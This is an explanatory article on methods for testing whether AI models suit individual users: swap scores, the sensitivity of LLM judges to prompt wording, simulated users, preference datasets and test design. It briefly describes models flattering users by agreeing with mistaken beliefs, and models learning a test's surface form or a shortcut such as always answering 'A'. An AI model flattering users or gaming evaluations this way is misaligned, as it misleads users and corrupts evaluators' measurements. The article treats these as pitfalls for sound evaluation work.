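Swap score = ½ [(s_A(a) − s_A(b)) + (s_B(b) − s_B(a))]

Suppose they give these scores out of ten.

| | Response for A | Response for B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from A | 8 | 5 |
| Scores from B | 6 | 7 |

A prefers their own response by 3 points and B by 1, so the swap score, which is the average, is 2. Suppose the response for A had a clearer layout that both users valued at 2 extra points. A would give it 10 and B would give it 8. A's preference for their own response would rise to 5 and B's would fall to −1, but the average would still be 2. The swap score is therefore unaffected by improvements that both users value equally, or by a user's habit of giving high scores.

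Comparing a personalised response with a generic one can't show whether people prefer it because it suits them or because it is better in general. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people to compare several versions of a small Llama model. One version had learned from each person's own ratings, collected two years earlier, and another from everyone's ratings pooled together. People rated the individual version 5.8 points out of 100 above the original model and the pooled version 4.3 points above it. About three quarters of the apparent benefit of personalisation therefore came from training that wasn't specific to the person.

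The swap score can be high even when both responses are poor, if each user dislikes their own less, so the users should also score a generic response. If A and B want the same thing, even a perfect model will score about zero, so the tester needs pairs of people with different tastes. Flattery can also raise the score. After controlling for length and other traits, Kirk and colleagues still found in *PRISM-X* that people gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations. If a model agrees with a mistaken belief that only A holds, A may prefer that response and B may not, so someone has to check the facts separately.

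A related measure called PerSEval, as *Not All Is Lost* (2026) describes it, gives a model credit for writing different headlines for two readers only if each headline matches what its reader expected. Other researchers give the model a stranger's history and measure how much its score drops. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) points out that a stranger's history also covers different subjects, so the drop may have little to do with preferences. The swap test partly removes this problem because both users send the same request. But if the model fills A's answer with gardening examples, B may mark it down just for being about gardening.

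### How much a judge's verdict depends on its prompt

Human scores are slow and expensive to collect, so testers often use language models as judges instead. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested whether 25 such judges give the same verdict when the question is reworded. They used 880 items and gave each judge two wordings of the same question, such as whether a statement is "factually correct" and whether it is "accurate". They also repeated the instructions unchanged. To measure the effect of rewording, they subtracted the agreement between the two wordings from the agreement between repeats, so ordinary noise doesn't count against the judge.

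| Task | Average loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the response that people preferred | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treated 2 points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, and after accounting for this, the researchers could show a loss of more than 2 points only on the first two tasks. They tested no OpenAI models, and nobody independently confirmed that the paired instructions require the same judgement.

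Most of the instability in the coherence ratings came from having five options. When the researchers grouped the ratings into high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. Choosing between two responses therefore seems safer for a model judge than scoring them. The swap test can also use choices, by counting how often users pick the response written for them. If both users pick the same response because it is better, only one has picked their own, so the rate is 50%, as expected when there is no personal fit.

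A judge can also seem less sensitive to rewording because its ratings have become less consistent overall. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated coherence inside an agent program instead of through a direct connection, its agreement with itself on identical prompts fell from almost 100% to 68%, while its agreement across wordings fell from 79% to 56%. The gap between the two, which is the apparent effect of rewording, therefore shrank from 21 points to 12. A consistent judge may also be consistently wrong. On coherence, only six of the 25 judges matched the experts' rating more than 40% of the time, when answering "4" every time would have matched it 35% of the time.

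### Can a model stand in for a particular person?

A judge that accurately predicts what people prefer on average can still be poor at predicting what one person prefers. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and their four conversations, each with a different model, and asked it to rank the conversations as the participant would. Averaged over all participants, GPT-4o's preferences among the four models had a 0.99 correlation with the participants' preferences. But it picked the individual's favorite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favorite 69% of the time.

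GPT-4o did worse when it also played the user in the conversations, matching the person's favorite 32% of the time. It ranked the model listed first as best in 45% of trials and the one listed last in 7%. A swap test depends entirely on differences between individuals, so a judge like this would miss most of what the test is meant to measure. But GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers gave it only a simple description of each person.

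Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, where they built and tested a system that writes reports tailored to a scholar's interests. The system did well on automatic measures with simulated users, but 21 researchers who tried it were dissatisfied with 27% of its output. Their complaints included nine common faults that the automatic measures had missed, such as profiles that overstated someone's expertise. None of four model judges, given the same material as the researchers, predicted which outputs they had liked significantly better than always giving the more common answer would. Balepur and colleagues also reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a major conference on language processing, only two of which included studies with real end users.

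High agreement between a model judge and people is weak evidence here if those people aren't the user. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of a group of graduate students 90% of the time. But the students worked from a written profile of someone else, so the figure shows that the judge interprets a profile much as other readers do. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had 47 listeners assess recommendations made for them, which is a better check. The model judge approved 17% of the episodes when the listener did not.

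Testers can check whether an evaluator is using a user's profile by giving it the wrong one. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator with no profile preferred the unpersonalised response in 62.5% of comparisons. Giving it the user's true profile lowered this to 54.8%, and scrambling the profile undid 57% of that shift. Much of the effect therefore depended on having the right profile, but some of it may come from having any profile.

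A panel of judges helps less than expected because their errors overlap. *LLMAdBench* (2026) found that five of its eight judges agreed more with one another than with the other three. The pooled judgments of all eight were less accurate than those of one small model trained on human preferences.

Examples of a person's past decisions are more useful. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 people and used some of each person's judgments to predict the rest. This raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over a judge given no information about the person. Spoken explanations helped most, while records of how the person had used the interface often made the predictions worse.

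Simulated users can also behave differently from people in conversation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulated users brought the same problems to a customer-service agent. The simulated users cooperated more, gave more information at the start and rarely complained about errors, which made the agent look more successful than it was with people. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76 out of 100, compared with 93 for one group of people measured against another. The people were acting out assigned tasks, so the gap could be different with ordinary customers.

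Results from PrefDisco and other tests of whether a model asks good questions warrant caution, because a simulated user never gets tired of answering. Simulated users match people more closely on some tasks. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulated users with detailed profiles rated mathematics tutoring and help with documents much as people did, with a correlation of about 0.7. Simulators are therefore a cheap way to find faults early, but showing that a model suits individuals requires ratings from those individuals.

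### Ratings from the same people

Repeated ratings are needed to tell a judge's errors from a person's own inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. If each choice independently matches the person's usual preference with probability q, two choices agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this equal to 0.68 gives q = 0.8. Under this simple model, a judge that always picked the response the person usually prefers would match only 80% of their choices.

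Several public datasets contain many ratings from each person. PRISM has about 68,000 ratings from 1,500 people, or roughly 46 each. The follow-up by Kirk and colleagues adds about 128 judgments from each of the 530 people who returned. Older data may also stay useful, since 92% of participants, when shown what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

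Community Alignment is larger, with 3,603 people in five countries and a median of 67 comparisons each, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Some people contributed far more, and *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) selected 200 with a median of 225 usable pairs. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) studies fewer people in more depth, with 40 participants who each compared about 3,750 pairs of Reddit post summaries.

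None of these datasets can supply a swap score, because no two people scored responses written for each other. In PRISM, participants also wrote their own prompts, so they rarely saw the same responses. But the datasets can help a tester find people with clearly different tastes and check how well a judge predicts those tastes.

### Letting users write the tests

The person who writes the instructions can also decide which answers are correct. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) asked 16 university students to write instructions for a model that moderates comments on a campus forum or a restaurant review site. The students had to decide where harsh criticism becomes a personal attack. They used each of two versions of an editor for up to ten minutes. In the basic version, they wrote their own test comments. The full version suggested difficult comments, had students explain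 why the model's decision was wrong, generated similar cases and proposed changes to the instructions.

Afterwards, each student labelled 20 new comments as acceptable or problematic, and the researchers had the model apply the student's instructions to the same comments. They compared the results using an F1 score, which is high only if the model catches most of the comments the student considers problematic and flags few others. The average was 0.69 with the full editor and 0.56 with the basic one. Students also built larger test sets with the full editor (an average of 14 comments, compared with 8), and a greater share of those comments exposed a mistake (52%, compared with 27%).

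No general benchmark could have produced these scores, because two students could label the same comment differently and both be right. The study can't show which feature of the editor helped, and 20 comments per student is very few. The students also labelled the comments after using the editor, which may have changed their views. Having them label some comments both before and after would show how much their views changed.

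### How large the test must be

In a sample of 100 menus, the share with potatoes would typically vary by about 5 percentage points through chance alone. A tester would need about 380 menus for each version of the request to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 60% to 50%. Spreading the runs over many requests is usually better than repeating one, because the result then doesn't depend on dinner menus alone. For example, 200 requests with 10 runs of each version would give 2,000 answers per version.

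Suppose swap scores vary between pairs of users with a standard deviation of 3 points. About 18 pairs would give the same 80% chance of detecting an average score of 2 points, but detecting an average of half a point would take about 280. Small effects are realistic. In *PRISM-X*, the individual version of the model beat the pooled version by only 1.5 points out of 100, which was barely distinguishable from chance with 530 people. Testing a claim about one user, rather than about users on average, requires many requests from that user.

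### Keeping a model from learning the test

Once a test is public, its requests and answers can end up in a model's training data. The model may then remember that "one of whom eats no pork" calls for a menu without pork, but be unable to handle an unfamiliar restriction. Changing a few words only partly solves this, since a model can also learn the general form of the edits. A tester should keep some requests private, write new ones after the model's release, and include kinds of edits that the model's developers have not seen.

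A model tuned to this combined test might learn that phrases beginning "one of whom" matter and that sentences about the user's job don't. To catch this, the tester can add cases where the reverse is true. "One of whom owns no car" shouldn't affect the menu. "I work at the tax office" is irrelevant to dinner but matters if the user asks whether they can accept a gift from a local business. A model that has learned only the form of the edits will get these cases wrong.

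A test can also reward a shortcut. An earlier version of *JudgeSense*, which its authors withdrew, always put the correct option first in the paired comparisons, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. Bellibatlu and colleagues now present each pair in both orders. Before using any test, it is worth trying it on a few deliberately simple programs, such as one that always gives the same menu, one that picks a menu at random, and one that mentions the user's job in every answer. If any of them scores well, the test needs fixing.
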